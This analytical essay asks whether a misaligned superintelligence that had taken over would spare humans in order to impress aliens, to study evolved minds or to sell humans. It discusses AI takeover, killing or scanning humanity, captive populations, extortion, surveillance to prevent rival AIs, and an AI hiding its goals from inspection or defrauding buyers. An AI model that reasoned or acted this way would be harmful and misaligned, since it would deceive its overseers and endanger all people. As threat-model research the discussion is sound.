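Aliens might not need to know what happened on Earth if they could examine the AI directly. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds and check whether they are honest. If that proved too hard, AIs might redesign themselves so that others could easily see they were trustworthy, or two AIs might jointly oversee the building of a third that both trusted to represent their interests. They are writing about AIs on Earth, but the same methods could work between an AI and aliens.

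Aliens would use the AI's treatment of humans only to guess whether it would keep a treaty once it could gain by breaking it. If they could work that out by examining its reasoning, they wouldn't need that evidence. They could tell whether the AI was trustworthy regardless of whether it had killed everyone or kept eight billion people happy.

A jointly built AI would also make the record unnecessary, because neither side would have to trust the other. Each side would check the new AI's design and then give it control of, say, the forces along the border. The new AI would enforce the treaty against whichever side broke it.

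The blogger guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AIs would have trouble trusting each other after robbing humanity, because each would wonder whether it was next. The other American states could take Alaska's wealth, roughly $1 trillion, by amending the constitution, and they could easily win a war over it. In guive's view, they don't mainly because nobody's property would feel safe afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of argument by saying that nobody who sees a man collect eggs from his own hen concludes that he is a thief. The other states would worry because they have the same legal position as Alaska, but aliens might not see their position as similar to humanity's. Aliens who could inspect the AI could also find out whether it was planning to rob them.

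Defenders of the good-conduct argument reply that an AI that opens its mind to a stranger reveals its abilities, its goals and any weaknesses the stranger could exploit. It can't be sure that the stranger isn't more advanced. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks, the stranger is probably a misaligned AI too, and it may be clever enough to look trustworthy under inspection while hiding its goals. Defenders therefore consider living humans safer evidence, because the AI can show them to aliens without opening its mind.

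The danger of exposure is real, but it depends on how unequal the two sides are. Sandberg's talk *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations* lists nearly equal technology among the things that could prevent war between expanding civilizations. Two civilizations that have been advancing for hundreds of millions of years may both be close to the limits of what physics allows. Neither would then have much to fear from a stronger partner, and each would mostly reveal things the other already knew. If the gap were large, the weaker side could refuse inspection and propose a jointly built AI instead, but it would have to worry that the stronger side had hidden a flaw in the design.

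Aliens could be deceived about the humans at least as easily as about the AI's mind. A civilization that could fake an entire mind well enough to fool a superintelligence could also fake a few billion contented people. Aliens who distrusted an inspection of the AI's mind because it might be faked would have even less reason to trust a population that the AI had raised, taught and possibly manufactured.

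Distance is a more serious problem for inspection. Sandberg also warned that deals are difficult when the parties are too far apart to act at the same time. The aliens could examine the part of the AI at the border, but the rest would be spread across a million galaxies, and some of it might have changed its goals since it last communicated with that part. The part at the border could therefore be honest and still be wrong about what the rest would do. This would be less of a problem for a jointly built AI, which would only need to be strong enough to hold the border.

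Mind inspection might not work completely, but it would probably still be more informative than a human population that the AI could have faked. So an AI that expected to rely on inspection would have little reason to keep people alive as evidence of its character.

Inspection could still give a misaligned AI another reason to spare humans. Aliens who could read the AI's memories would find out what it had done to its creators, which they could hardly learn any other way. An AI that had killed everyone on Earth could then no longer count on hiding it. Most aliens might not care, but an alien AI that was loyal to its own makers might care a great deal.

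## Humans as a guide to how other evolved species think

The alien-model argument avoids the problem of verification because the AI would keep people for its own use, as evidence about aliens it has not met. An early version appeared in a 2010 LessWrong comment. The commenter expected humanity to have immense historical importance for a superintelligence and to be one of its clues to what aliens are like. On this view, most AIs would have a reason to preserve humanity even if their programmers had taken no special care about safety. One objection in the discussion was that a superintelligence might not need actual humans to model aliens well. A reply was that people use so little of the solar system that even a slight doubt about the model might justify keeping them. A further objection was that killing everyone early might slightly reduce the chance of someone stopping the AI.

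The longer exchange under *Wanted: "The AIs Will Need Humans" Arguments* came two years later. There the proposer applied the claim even to an AI that wanted only gold atoms, but did not think the claim held for all superintelligences, or even for 99% of the likely ones. The proposer expected aliens to become the biggest threat to whatever civilization descends from ours, and thought an AI would be unlikely to casually throw away evidence about them.

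Turchin, who suggested simulating the human past to predict alien AIs, connects the idea to the Fermi paradox. The simulations would help the AI estimate how likely its own development was, and so how many other civilizations have produced AIs. But simulations that begin with humans can show only the AIs that humans might have built. To find out how often intelligence evolves, the AI would have to start its simulations at the origin of life, and most of those simulations would presumably contain no humans.

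*Distant SIs*, an article on AI design, also says that a sufficiently advanced AI would naturally think about aliens when trying to explain the Fermi paradox. It suggests designing the first AI not to think about aliens at all. Such an AI would have no use for humans as a guide to how aliens think.

The argument depends on evolution working under some of the same pressures everywhere. If it does, other species that built technological civilizations would probably resemble humans in some ways, and the AI should be able to learn something about those species by studying humans. People mostly disagree about how close the resemblance would be and whether the AI could learn the same things from other sources.

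### What a single species can show

For an AI, humanity's existence is poor evidence that evolution has produced other technological species. An AI must have had makers, so it will find a technological species in its past however rare such species are. This doesn't hold if the AI reasons by the self-indication assumption, which favours theories with many observers.

Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, describes a related mistake. Some astronomers have treated fossils showing that brains grew larger relative to bodies over 200 million years as evidence that evolution tends towards intelligence. Lineweaver replies that people chose to look at brain size because humans have extremely large brains. Tracing nose length through the ancestors of elephants would show an equally impressive trend towards long noses. In most lineages that split off from ours, relative brain size stayed about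 the same after the split.

Humans could still show what a technological species is like, supposing that others exist. How much they could show depends on whether such species differ from one another more than individual people do. Suppose the AI wants to know how readily technological species attack strangers, measured on some scale. Let σₛ be the spread between species and σₚ the spread between individuals of the same species. If the AI estimates the average across all technological species by studying n people, its typical error is

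√(σₛ² + σₚ²/n)

Studying more people shrinks only the second term. Here is what happens with invented values of 10 for σₛ and 5 for σₚ.

| What the AI studies | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 person | 11.2 |
| 100 people | 10.01 |
| 8 billion people | 10.00 |
| 100 people and 100 members of one alien species | 7.1 |

Nearly all the benefit of a large human population comes from the first hundred people. The real σₚ may be even smaller compared with σₛ than it is here. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill as close neighbours in the space of all possible minds, with almost identical brains, even though their personalities seem vastly different to us.

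The formula understates the argument because it treats study as a kind of opinion poll, when the AI could also learn why people behave as they do. If it found that human groups attack strangers mainly when food is short and they can't tell what the strangers intend, it could consider whether a given alien species had ever lived in similar conditions. An explanation like that might apply to species very unlike humans, and it would account for some of the spread between species. The AI might need to watch many human societies in different circumstances to find one, which is a much better reason for a long study than the hope of finding a few more unusual individuals.

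### Which traits might recur

In convergent evolution, unrelated lineages evolve similar features in response to similar problems. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien* (2021), the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum, who wrote *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*, argues that this should also happen across planets. Flight evolved four times on Earth, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, each time with wings, because physics allows very few ways to move through air. Other features are accidents. Humans have four limbs because a fish with four fins crawled out of the sea almost 400 million years ago, and we could easily have had six or eight.

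An AI preparing to meet aliens would care more about how they think than about what their bodies are like. Kershenbaum expects cooperation wherever it benefits both sides. He also expects any species that builds radio telescopes to have language, because building one requires many individuals to share a very large number of ideas. Such a species' ancestors must have benefited from curiosity, and they may well have sung and told stories, because on Earth those activities held groups together long before anyone did science. He is less sure about family loyalty. Animals on Earth favour their relatives because relatives share their genes, and nobody knows what aliens have in place of genes.

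Bostrom's list of likely alien motives is similar. He would not be surprised if an evolved alien cared about food, injury, predators or its offspring. If it came from a social species, it might also be loyal to its own group, resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. These last three would affect how it negotiated, so an AI would have good reason to understand them.

Kershenbaum sometimes goes further. Rabie quotes him in *To understand what aliens may look like, find a mirror* as saying that aliens we could converse with would be "remarkably like us". He has also told the University of Cambridge that it would be justifiable to call intelligent aliens human if they had language, culture and a society like ours. Both statements are about aliens already selected for being similar to people, but the AI would also have to worry about aliens with whom conversation was impossible.

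Sceptics think even the moderate version relies too much on examples from one planet. *Humans in Funny Suits* mocks science fiction for using actors in make-up as aliens and explaining their resemblance to humans by convergent evolution. Kangaroos are also mammals, yet they look much less like us than chimpanzees do.

Lineweaver gives the more careful objection, that species which evolved similar traits separately on Earth had already shared most of their history. Species that evolved eyes separately had shared ancestors for about 3,500 million years and been apart for only about 500 million, or about 12% of their history. They made their eyes with the same light-sensitive proteins and many of the same regulatory genes. Dolphins and humans both evolved large brains, but their common ancestor 85 million years ago already had a head, a small brain and genes that could adjust the brain's size.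 Aliens would have none of this shared ancestry. Lineweaver concludes that the minds most like ours are here on Earth.

Kershenbaum answers one form of this objection. The common ancestor of humans and octopuses was also the ancestor of nearly every other animal, and few of those are intelligent, so humans and octopuses can't simply have inherited intelligence from it. This is true, but Lineweaver's objection is about the inherited materials from which both lineages later evolved intelligence. The objection is weaker against predicting that aliens would have wings, because the physics of flight would be the same for creatures made of anything. It is much stronger against predicting that they would share the finer details of human psychology, which nobody has derived from physics or from the mathematics of evolution.

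Some predictions avoid the problem because they come from evolutionary theory rather than from counting cases. Anything much more complex than a self-copying molecule should be a product of natural selection, which requires only inherited differences that affect reproduction. On Earth, the largest increases in complexity came when separate units merged into one, as single cells did in the first many-celled organisms. Such a merger can last only if something removes nearly all the conflict between the units. Human bodies do this by growing from a single cell, so all their cells carry the same genes. Some biologists therefore expect complex aliens to be made of units within units, with some means of preventing conflict at every level. But the AI could learn very little from this about whether aliens keep treaties, and it could study the same principle in ants instead of humans.

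### Common among aliens but rare on Earth

Humans are a useful guide to aliens only if they share a trait with them that the AI can't study just as well in other species. This requirement rules out most of the safest predictions about aliens.

| Trait | Would technological aliens have it? | Other species on Earth that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding injury and seeking energy | Almost certainly, if they evolved | Nearly all animals |
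| Cooperating for mutual benefit | Very likely | Many, including bees and the flowers they pollinate |
| Favouring relatives | Depends on how they inherit traits | Many, including ants and termites |
| Open-ended language | Likely | None known |
| Stories, art and philosophy | Plausible | None known |
| Building advanced machines | Yes, by definition | None |

Only the traits in the last three rows give the AI much reason to study humans in particular. Each of these traits has appeared only once, so they also have the least evidence from convergence. Lineweaver points out that dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without building a radio telescope, so some kind of intelligence isn't enough to produce a technological species.

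Astronomers and biologists have argued for decades about whether such species should be common. The astronomer Carl Sagan was looking for what he called functional equivalents of humans, meaning any creatures able to build and operate radio telescopes. He thought many evolutionary routes might lead to that ability, each improbable but together quite likely. The biologist Ernst Mayr replied that high intelligence had evolved in only one of more than 28 major groups of animals, or perhaps two if octopuses and their relatives count.

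Neither position helps the alien-model argument much. If Mayr was right, technological aliens are rare, and the AI may never meet any. If Sagan was right, they may be common but have reached technology by routes very different from ours, which would make humans a poor guide to most of them. The argument is strongest if evolution often produces technological species and nearly always does so by a route like the human one, which is possible but can't be established from one example.

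### Other things an AI could study

The critics in the 2012 exchange listed several substitutes for existing humans. The AI could study animals, other AIs and their history, or new life forms it had designed. It could also raise or simulate some humans when it wanted them, without keeping the present population alive.

Studying animals would help the AI tell which traits are peculiar to humans and which are general. When Kershenbaum slowed down a recording of a dolphin's whistle, it sounded rather like a wolf's howl. He explains that both animals call over long distances through surroundings that distort sound, and that varying the pitch preserves the message. Research on humans alone would not have revealed that pattern. According to Universe Today's *Alien Minds I*, a report on a workshop about extraterrestrial intelligence, the only available clues to alien minds come from the evolution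 of mind and perception on Earth. Those clues include animals as well as people, but Lineweaver's point about shared ancestry applies to animals too, so crows, octopuses and humans don't count as three independent experiments.

An AI with spare planets and hundreds of millions of years to wait could design life with different starting chemistry, vary the environment and see which kinds of mind evolved. This would let it test hypotheses directly, whereas with human history it can only look for patterns after the fact. The defender of the argument replied that research on non-human life would leave out some of the most interesting parts of the AI's own origin.

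An AI that simulated the evolution of intelligence would have a more practical reason not to ignore humans. It would need to know whether its simulations were realistic, and humanity is the only technological species it could check them against. If the simulations kept producing creatures that developed science without ever going to war, the AI would want to know why humans were different. Accurate information about humans would therefore be valuable even to an AI that relied mainly on designed life, though that information might not have to come from living people.

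### How much study would be enough

Another critic asked why an AI would need to keep humans for long. The critic argued that one generation should provide more than enough data, and is a very short time for a machine that expects to last for aeons. The defender estimated that the AI would need humans for billions of years, arguing that they offer a great deal of evidence about aliens that might threaten its survival, and that it would be hard to learn everything from them.

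The formula above favours the critic if the AI mainly wants to know what people are like. The defender has a better case if the AI wants to know how civilizations change, because a single generation can't show whether a society becomes more peaceful over ten thousand years or whether its values drift in a predictable direction. But people under an AI's control would no longer be a typical young civilization. To see how one develops by itself, the AI would have to leave them largely alone, with enough freedom to build advanced technology, and they might then build a rival AI.

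Even if there were always more to learn about humans, that alone would not give the AI enough reason to keep them alive. There is always more to learn about the pebbles on a beach, but that doesn't justify studying them for a billion years. As the critics pointed out, keeping humans would still have to be a better use of resources than anything else the AI could think of.

The study would also have diminishing returns, with each extra unit of resources giving the AI fewer insights about aliens, and fewer still that it could act on. This makes the argument more plausible in one way, since the AI would need only a tiny share of an interstellar civilization's resources to learn most of what humans could teach it. It also means the AI might keep very few people or end the study early. Turchin answers that an AI can't know in advance which information will be critical, so it should preserve all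 of it. That is a reason for caution while the AI knows almost nothing about aliens, but it applies to beetles and rock formations as well as to humans.

### If the aliens are machines

An AI from Earth would probably meet aliens long after their biological stage. Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything to Be an Alien* presents the view, shared by the astronomers Martin Rees and Seth Shostak among others, that the most advanced aliens will be "postbiological". Based on the human case, it suggests that this change may take only a few hundred years. If the aliens' civilization is 500 million years old when the AI meets it, the change would have taken up about a millionth of its history.

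One of the 2012 critics concluded that other AIs would be a better guide than humans, and that the AI could learn more from them because AIs can be much more diverse. *What can we say about the cosmic host* compares the study of superintelligence to astrobiology, since neither field has anything to experiment on. A superintelligence would have an advantage over today's researchers because it could experiment on itself and on copies with different goals.

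Studying humans might still help a misaligned AI predict what alien AIs will do. Bostrom describes three ways to predict a superintelligence's behavior. If its designers gave it the goals they intended, an observer can predict those goals by understanding the designers. If it began as a digital copy of a biological brain, it may have inherited that brain's motives. And whatever its final goals are, it will probably pursue things that help with almost any goal, such as staying in existence.

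The AI wouldn't need humans to predict that an agent would want to survive, because it could work out why from its own case. But to predict the goals of a loyal or copied AI, it would have to guess what an evolved species wants, and humans are its best example. An alien AI could still have goals that its makers chose half a billion years earlier. Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later.

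Studying humans is more useful to the AI if other species often succeed at alignment. Humans failed to align the AI from Earth, and it knows how its goals came to differ from what they wanted. If most species fail in the same way, the goals of alien AIs will reflect accidents of training more than the wishes of their makers. The AI could investigate those accidents by training other AIs, without help from humans.

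According to *Distant SIs*, the ability to model a dangerous mind is one thing that could make it risky for an AI to think about distant superintelligences. If a detailed model of a hostile superintelligence is dangerous, humans are much safer to study. In a comment on the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano says he finds the worry about simulating a hostile superintelligence "really unconcerning". The relative safety of studying humans seems a weak reason to keep them alive, because the AI could study less capable AIs instead.

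### What an encounter would add

Once the AI meets aliens, it can study them directly. The person who proposed the argument in 2012 conceded that contact with advanced aliens would make human history less important, but expected the AI to remain interested in primitive aliens. In the numerical example, finding a second technological species reduces the typical error from 10 to 7.1. An AI in the grabby aliens model might eventually border on a dozen civilizations. If it had studied all twelve, also studying humans would reduce its error from about 2.9 to 2.8, or about 4%. It would also learn far more about each neighbour by dealing with it than from any average.

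Evidence from humans is therefore most useful before the first meeting, when the AI has to decide how heavily to arm its frontier and how to introduce itself. A mistake then could do the AI serious harm, and it might not get a second chance. This gives the AI some reason to keep learning from humans until first contact, even if each extra century of study adds little.

The AI might get better evidence well before then. If Mills and colleagues are right, the Milky Way may contain less advanced species that it could study. Light from an expanding civilization would also reach the AI long before the civilization's ships did, so the AI could observe how fast the aliens expanded, what they built and whether they left other species alone. It might still not know how they negotiated, and human diplomacy would be one of its few sources of ideas about that. If the aliens expanded at close to the speed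 of light, the AI would have much less warning and would have to rely on its models for longer.

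## Living people, stored minds or records

An AI that wanted humans available for a meeting with aliens would not need to keep humanity as it is now. It could leave people to run a free civilization, hold a small population captive, scan people's brains and let their bodies die, save only genomes and historical records, or keep nothing. A detailed enough scan would let the AI run a person's mind as a computer program, usually called an upload.

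These options differ enormously in size. Turchin estimates that a small group of people would need a space base of several thousand tons or less, while a few milligrams of advanced storage could hold exabytes of data about humans (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). At his allowance of about ten tons of habitat per person, the base would hold a few hundred people. Several exabytes could hold the genome of everyone alive, at less than a gigabyte each. If a brain scan needs ten bytes for each of the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections, the same storage would hold only a few thousand minds. Storage for scans of eight billion people would weigh about eight kilograms at one exabyte per milligram.

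Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the options in a similar order in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. In his ranking, an AI would give up the most by protecting Earth's environment, less by keeping people alive in shelters, and the least by keeping only uploads.

| What the AI keeps | As evidence of good conduct | As a model of evolved minds | As something to trade |
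|---|---|---|---|
| A free civilization | Good, if aliens can check it | Best for seeing how a civilization develops by itself | Suits buyers who want people left alone |
| A small captive population | Poor, and possibly damaging | Good for individuals, poor for societies | Suits buyers who want live specimens |
| Scanned brains | Depends on whether aliens think scanning kills | Very good, if the AI can run them accurately | Suits most buyers, and easy to copy |
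| Genomes and historical records | Almost none | Fair, since the AI could grow new people | Suits buyers who want information |
| Nothing | None | Only what the AI remembers | Nothing to sell |

An AI that had learned from human writing could hardly keep nothing, because its own memory would already contain a great deal about people.

### What each purpose needs

A free civilization would be the best evidence of good conduct, and captives would count against the AI. Scans are harder to judge, because people disagree about whether scanning someone kills them. Soares counts it as death. In his notes, Greenblatt counts it as death when the person didn't agree to it and would still object after thinking it over. Aliens might disagree too. A digital civilization whose founders had uploaded themselves might see scanning as a normal step in a species' history, while biological aliens might see it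 as a massacre. An AI that wanted a good reputation with both would have to ask people before scanning them and keep alive everyone who refused.

Wanting to study people gives the AI much less reason to keep them alive. A participant in the discussion of Soares' essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) pointed out that an AI trying to extract as much information as possible from people would at least stop them from interfering with its instruments, and might well kill them by scanning them. It would leave them free only if it wanted to know how they behave with almost no restrictions and couldn't simulate them well enough.

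An AI could have a reason to keep people alive if it wanted to see how a civilization changes over thousands of years, but a living civilization would give it only one history. With good scans, it could run the same society many times, changing the food supply or the neighbours each time. The AI would need to check that its uploads behaved like real people, but it could do that before the real people died. Once it had accurate uploads, the argument for keeping humans as a model of aliens would support keeping scans rather than living people.

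### Selling humans to aliens

Turchin's suggestion that an AI might sell humans, or information about them, to aliens has had more serious discussion than most ideas in his letter. Soares argues in his essay that an AI with no concern for people would destroy all life that began on Earth. In the comments, he agreed it was plausible that the AI would save people's "brain-states" and sell them to aliens. Later in the thread, he called this and similar replies relatively implausible, though he said he wasn't very confident either way. He still saw no plausible future in which humanity avoided something he would call death. Greenblatt replied that he found the alien scenarios plausible enough to expect an AI to keep humans alive if doing so took very few resources.

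Yudkowsky and Soares describe such a sale in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI keeps records of the people who once lived, and its probes eventually meet aliens whose own superintelligence protects them. Some of these aliens buy a copy of the records and run digital humans in a kind of zoo. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living after such an AI, though they don't consider it a happy one.

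Critics object that "aliens might want it" is true of any object. Aliens might want beetles, Bronze Age pottery or an exact map of the Sahara. The AI could not know which of these would sell, so it would have no special reason to keep humans. It could also cheat its buyers. If it met intelligent octopuses, it could claim that its makers had tentacles and then manufacture tentacled beings to sell. The evidence about re-created people suggests that the octopuses might never discover the fraud.

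One participant in the 2023 discussion asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI itself to want humans in a zoo, then suggested that there may be many alien civilizations, so some might care about humans even if the average one doesn't. This answers part of the objection, because aliens might care what happens to a living species for its own sake but are unlikely to care about a map in that way.

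The chance of finding a buyer depends on how many civilizations the AI's offers reach. Suppose one civilization in a hundred would trade for humans in some form. If the AI deals only with a dozen neighbours, the chance that at least one is a buyer is about 11%. If the neighbours pass its offers on until 300 civilizations have received them, the chance rises to about 95%. Scans could travel that far as radio or laser signals, but living people or their descendants would have to make the journey themselves.

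Greenblatt argues similarly in the notes that even if nearly every other power in the universe had better uses for its resources than rescuing humans, a few that spent a modest share on it could be enough. A reader of the notes was much less hopeful and gave a 5–10% chance that trade with aliens, including acausal trade as well as real meetings, would lead an AI to care even slightly about keeping people. The reader thought the aliens would need to be kind in a very specific way, regretting humanity's absence so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for it.

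This is a good objection if the buyers are simply benevolent, since they could probably do more good by creating happy beings than by paying a paperclip maximizer for humans. It doesn't apply to historians or collectors who want humans in particular, but they might be satisfied with scans. Some would prefer scans, because a scan made in the year of the takeover preserves people as they were when they built the AI, while a living population could change beyond recognition in half a billion years.

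Scans would also suit buyers who wanted living humans, since they could run the uploads or build new bodies for them. The AI could sell the same scans several times, although buyers could also resell them, which would lower the price. It would lose only the buyers who insisted that nobody had killed the humans in the meantime. Those buyers would be paying the AI for its past behaviour, so this is the good-conduct argument again, with the same difficulty of checking how the AI had behaved. Apart from that argument, trade gives the AI a reason to preserve something of humanity, but hardly any reason to keep people alive.

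Those who think the AI would keep living humans can answer that doing so would take a powerful AI only slightly more resources than storing scans, so even a few buyers who accept only living humans might justify the difference. If one civilization in a thousand were that strict, the AI would have about a 1% chance of finding one among a dozen neighbours.

### Killing people reversibly

Turchin recommends that an AI that must kill people do so reversibly, by freezing their brains or at least scanning them and preserving the contents almost forever. He also asks it to wait as long as possible and to make the deaths painless. The AI could bring people back if circumstances changed, and he expects matter and computation to be easier for it to obtain by then.

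Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. Living people have option value for an AI that isn't sure what it will need, but complete scans would have most of the same value. After scanning everyone, the AI could still sell humans, study them or rebuild a living population. It could no longer find out how their civilization would have developed undisturbed, or satisfy aliens who regarded the scanning as murder. Keeping people alive is then worthwhile only if

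q × v > c − s

where q is the chance that the AI will one day need people who have lived on without interruption, v is what it would gain by having them, c is the cost of keeping them alive, and s is the cost of making and storing the scans. Both sides of this comparison may be tiny. Showing that people would be cheap to keep is therefore not enough, because the AI might have almost nothing to gain by keeping them alive instead of scanning them.

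The AI may be unable to preserve people's minds when it has the most reason to kill them. While people could still switch it off, it might not have the machines to scan even one brain completely. If it killed people with a pandemic or a war, billions of brains would decay before it could freeze them. By the time it could scan everyone, people would probably no longer threaten it, so it would have less reason to kill them.

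An AI would also have reason to delay if it wasn't sure its scans had captured everything important. It could run some uploads and compare them with the people they came from, who would have to be alive for the comparison. That might take years or decades, but the AI probably wouldn't meet aliens for hundreds of millions of years after that.

The AI also wouldn't need to scan everyone. In the previous section's example, a hundred people gave the AI nearly all the statistical information it could get from eight billion. It might scan a few thousand people, let everyone else die permanently, and lose very little that it expected to use. Turchin answers that each person has a lot of unique information, which the AI could preserve now with few resources but might never be able to reconstruct. This is true, but the AI would need some reason to want any particular person's memories, and aliens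 would be unlikely to ask for them.

### What the lives would be like

Turchin quotes a Reddit user who compares the ways an AI might treat humans to the ways people treat animals. The AI might treat humans as wildlife, mostly leaving them alone but killing some when they caused trouble. It might keep them as livestock in comfortable surroundings, probably to produce some kind of information. It might also use them as working animals or keep them as pets.

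A free civilization would be closest to the wildlife case. Its members might live as well as people do now, or much better, but the AI would have to watch them closely to stop them from ever building a rival. People in a research colony would be closer to livestock, and their comfort would depend on what the AI was trying to learn.

One critic in the 2012 LessWrong exchange warned that scientific usefulness would not protect the quality or length of people's lives. An AI that wanted to recreate human history accurately would have a reason to include its famines, plagues and infant deaths. The critic had in mind simulated people, brains in vats and people unknowingly living in a staged world, and expected their lives to be short and as poor as those of most people in the past.

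The long wait for aliens makes captivity much worse. Suppose an AI kept 10,000 people captive at a time for 500 million years, and each lived 50 years. About 100 billion people would live and die in captivity, which is close to the number of humans born so far. If most of them had lives so bad that it would have been better never to be born, their captivity would be worse than extinction. An AI that ran uploads could put far more people through lives like these, and much faster.

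Aliens who cared about humans could improve these conditions by rewarding good treatment, but their concern would also make humans useful as hostages. Greenblatt notes that an AI might hurt people to carry out a threat, and that the results could be worse than death. He thinks an AI is unlikely to be actively motivated to harm people, because it is unclear why anyone would care about hurting such a powerless group, but extortion would be a reason. Aliens could refuse on principle to give in to extortion while still rewarding kindness, but they would have trouble telling extortion from kindness if the AI had decided how people lived for the previous half billion years.

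Storing human genomes would not save anyone alive today. The AI or its customers might eventually use the genomes to grow new people, who would be born in laboratories or zoos to be studied or displayed.

People stored as scans would feel nothing until someone ran them, and if nobody ever did, they would be no better off than the dead. Those who were run would depend entirely on their buyer, who could alter their memories first or run a thousand copies of them. Some people would rather die than risk this, including many who expect their souls to live on.

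## Whether the expected gain exceeds the cost

The condition p × g > c hides most of the difficulty inside g, the amount by which a meeting with aliens goes better for the AI because it kept people alive. Splitting both sides into parts gives

p × h × w × D > m + r

- p is the chance that the AI ever meets aliens who can help or harm it.
- h is the chance that having kept people alive changes the meeting in the AI's favour, minus the chance that it makes things worse.
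- w is the share of the AI's total resources that depends on this change. It would be 0.01 for a treaty worth 1% of what the AI holds, and 1 for a war that would destroy it.
- D is the discount factor, meaning how much the AI values something at the time of the meeting compared with the same thing now.
- m is the share of its resources that the AI gives up in matter, energy and time to keep people alive.
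- r is the share it expects to lose because living people might interfere, mainly by switching it off or building a rival.

The estimates of p in earlier sections ran from about 0.15 to nearly 1, but estimates of h could differ much more. For the good-conduct argument, the aliens would have to find out how the AI treated people, care about it, and act differently as a result. If each of these has a one in ten chance, h is one in a thousand, but nobody has a good way to estimate any of them. For the alien-model argument, h is the chance that the AI handles the meeting better because of something it could have learned only from living people.

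If the aliens start out suspicious, h also depends on m, because the AI can gain their trust only roughly in proportion to what it gives up. The inequality is easiest to satisfy if aliens trust strangers by default but shun known killers, because h can then stay the same even if m is very small.

### What keeping people alive would use up

Turchin bases his estimate on the International Space Station, which weighs about 300 tons and houses six people. He thinks an AI could manage with ten tons per person instead of fifty, so a habitat for all of humanity would weigh around 100 billion tons. The Earth weighs 60 billion times as much and makes up only about half of the easily reached solid material in the inner solar system, so the habitat would use less than one part in 100 billion of that material. Ten tons per person seems optimistic for a home that must grow food and block cosmic radiation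 indefinitely, but even a thousand times that weight would use only one part in 100 million.

Leaving people on Earth would use more. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would have to let through the light that falls on Earth, which Eliezer Yudkowsky puts at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total, or about one part in 2.2 billion. This figure assumes the AI lets through only the light heading for Earth. A plain hole in collectors at Mercury's distance would need to be about 30,000 times larger, because the Sun is wide and its light spreads out beyond the hole. More collectors farther out could catch nearly all of the excess. Human bodies need much less energy than Earth receives from the Sun. Yudkowsky allows 100 watts per person, or 800 billion watts for everyone, about two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output.

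These are all shares of one solar system, which would be a negligible part of what an expanding AI eventually held. Such an AI would lose more in the long run from any delay, because the later it sets out, the fewer galaxies it can reach.

Sparing people would delay the AI somewhat because rapid industrial growth would wreck their habitat. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argues that people are more likely to die from the side effects of industry on Earth's climate than from the loss of sunlight. The AI could avoid this by building more slowly, building elsewhere first, or moving people into shelters. He guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. If AI develops as fast as some pessimists expect, he thinks the delay would be only hours or days. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, says the delay would probably be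 less than a month and very likely less than a year.

By Ord's figures, about three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies become unreachable each year, so a month's delay loses the AI one part in 80 billion of them. The loss is greater if the AI has alien neighbours, because they keep expanding while it waits. If it would otherwise meet them on all sides after 800 million years, a month's delay moves each border inwards by half a month's travel, which loses about one part in six billion of its territory. The aliens who give the AI a reason to spare people therefore also make the share it loses by doing so about twelve times as large.

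Both results agree with Greenblatt's estimate that the delay would lose AIs well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Christiano guesses that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of those resources. These are admittedly rough guesses, but m could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and still be tiny.

### Why a low cost is not enough

Yudkowsky's example of a billionaire who does not give a stranger $77 merely because he can afford to is meant to show that a low cost is no reason to pay it. Yudkowsky adds that, at $77 each, the billionaire could pay for fewer than three billion things before his money ran out, and there are far more than three billion things he could pay for. Even if he spent at random, he would probably never give money to any particular stranger.

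Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that billionaires do give to charity. Others answered that billionaires choose their causes, so a stranger outside those causes still gets nothing. Christiano makes a better objection, which is that the cost is so small that even a slight preference for or against human survival would outweigh it, so people should argue about whether an AI would have such a preference. His position is compatible with Yudkowsky's. In the inequality, a tiny m means that a tiny expected gain is enough, but if h is zero, the AI should kill everyone to save a trillionth of its resources.

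The arguments from aliens are meant to show that h is above zero. Another of Yudkowsky's objections, which he makes about trade, applies to them. The billionaire will buy a cookie for $77 only if he values it at more than that and can't get one for less elsewhere. Likewise, an AI that wanted evidence about evolved minds, or something to offer aliens, would compare keeping people alive with the forms of preservation that take fewer resources before giving up even a billionth of what it has.

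Greenblatt suggests that an AI might have a slight reason to keep people alive, know that it does, and still never act on it. People and organisations are bad at pursuing very minor aims unrelated to their other work, even when those aims take very few resources, because planning for them and remembering them takes effort. He thinks it is plausible but unlikely that an AI would fail in this way, and that an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at such things than people.

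### The early danger

The discussion so far assumes that the AI is already secure. An AI that is not yet secure has much more to lose from leaving people alive, because they might still be able to stop it.

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people alone might not stand a chance against the AI, but a second superintelligence they built might. He expects killing everyone to be easier for the AI than building infrastructure that could survive any rival, or watching people closely enough to stop them from ever building one, even if they tried to evade the surveillance.

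A participant in the discussion replied that a mature AI could easily police people by assigning each person several superintelligent guards, which would not use much more energy than the people themselves. If each person had ten guards using 100 watts each, guarding eight billion people would take eight trillion watts. That is about two parts in 10¹⁴ of the Sun's output, but nearly half of all the power humanity uses today. The amount would be negligible for an AI with solar collectors in space, but an AI that still depended on Earth's power stations could not spare that much power.

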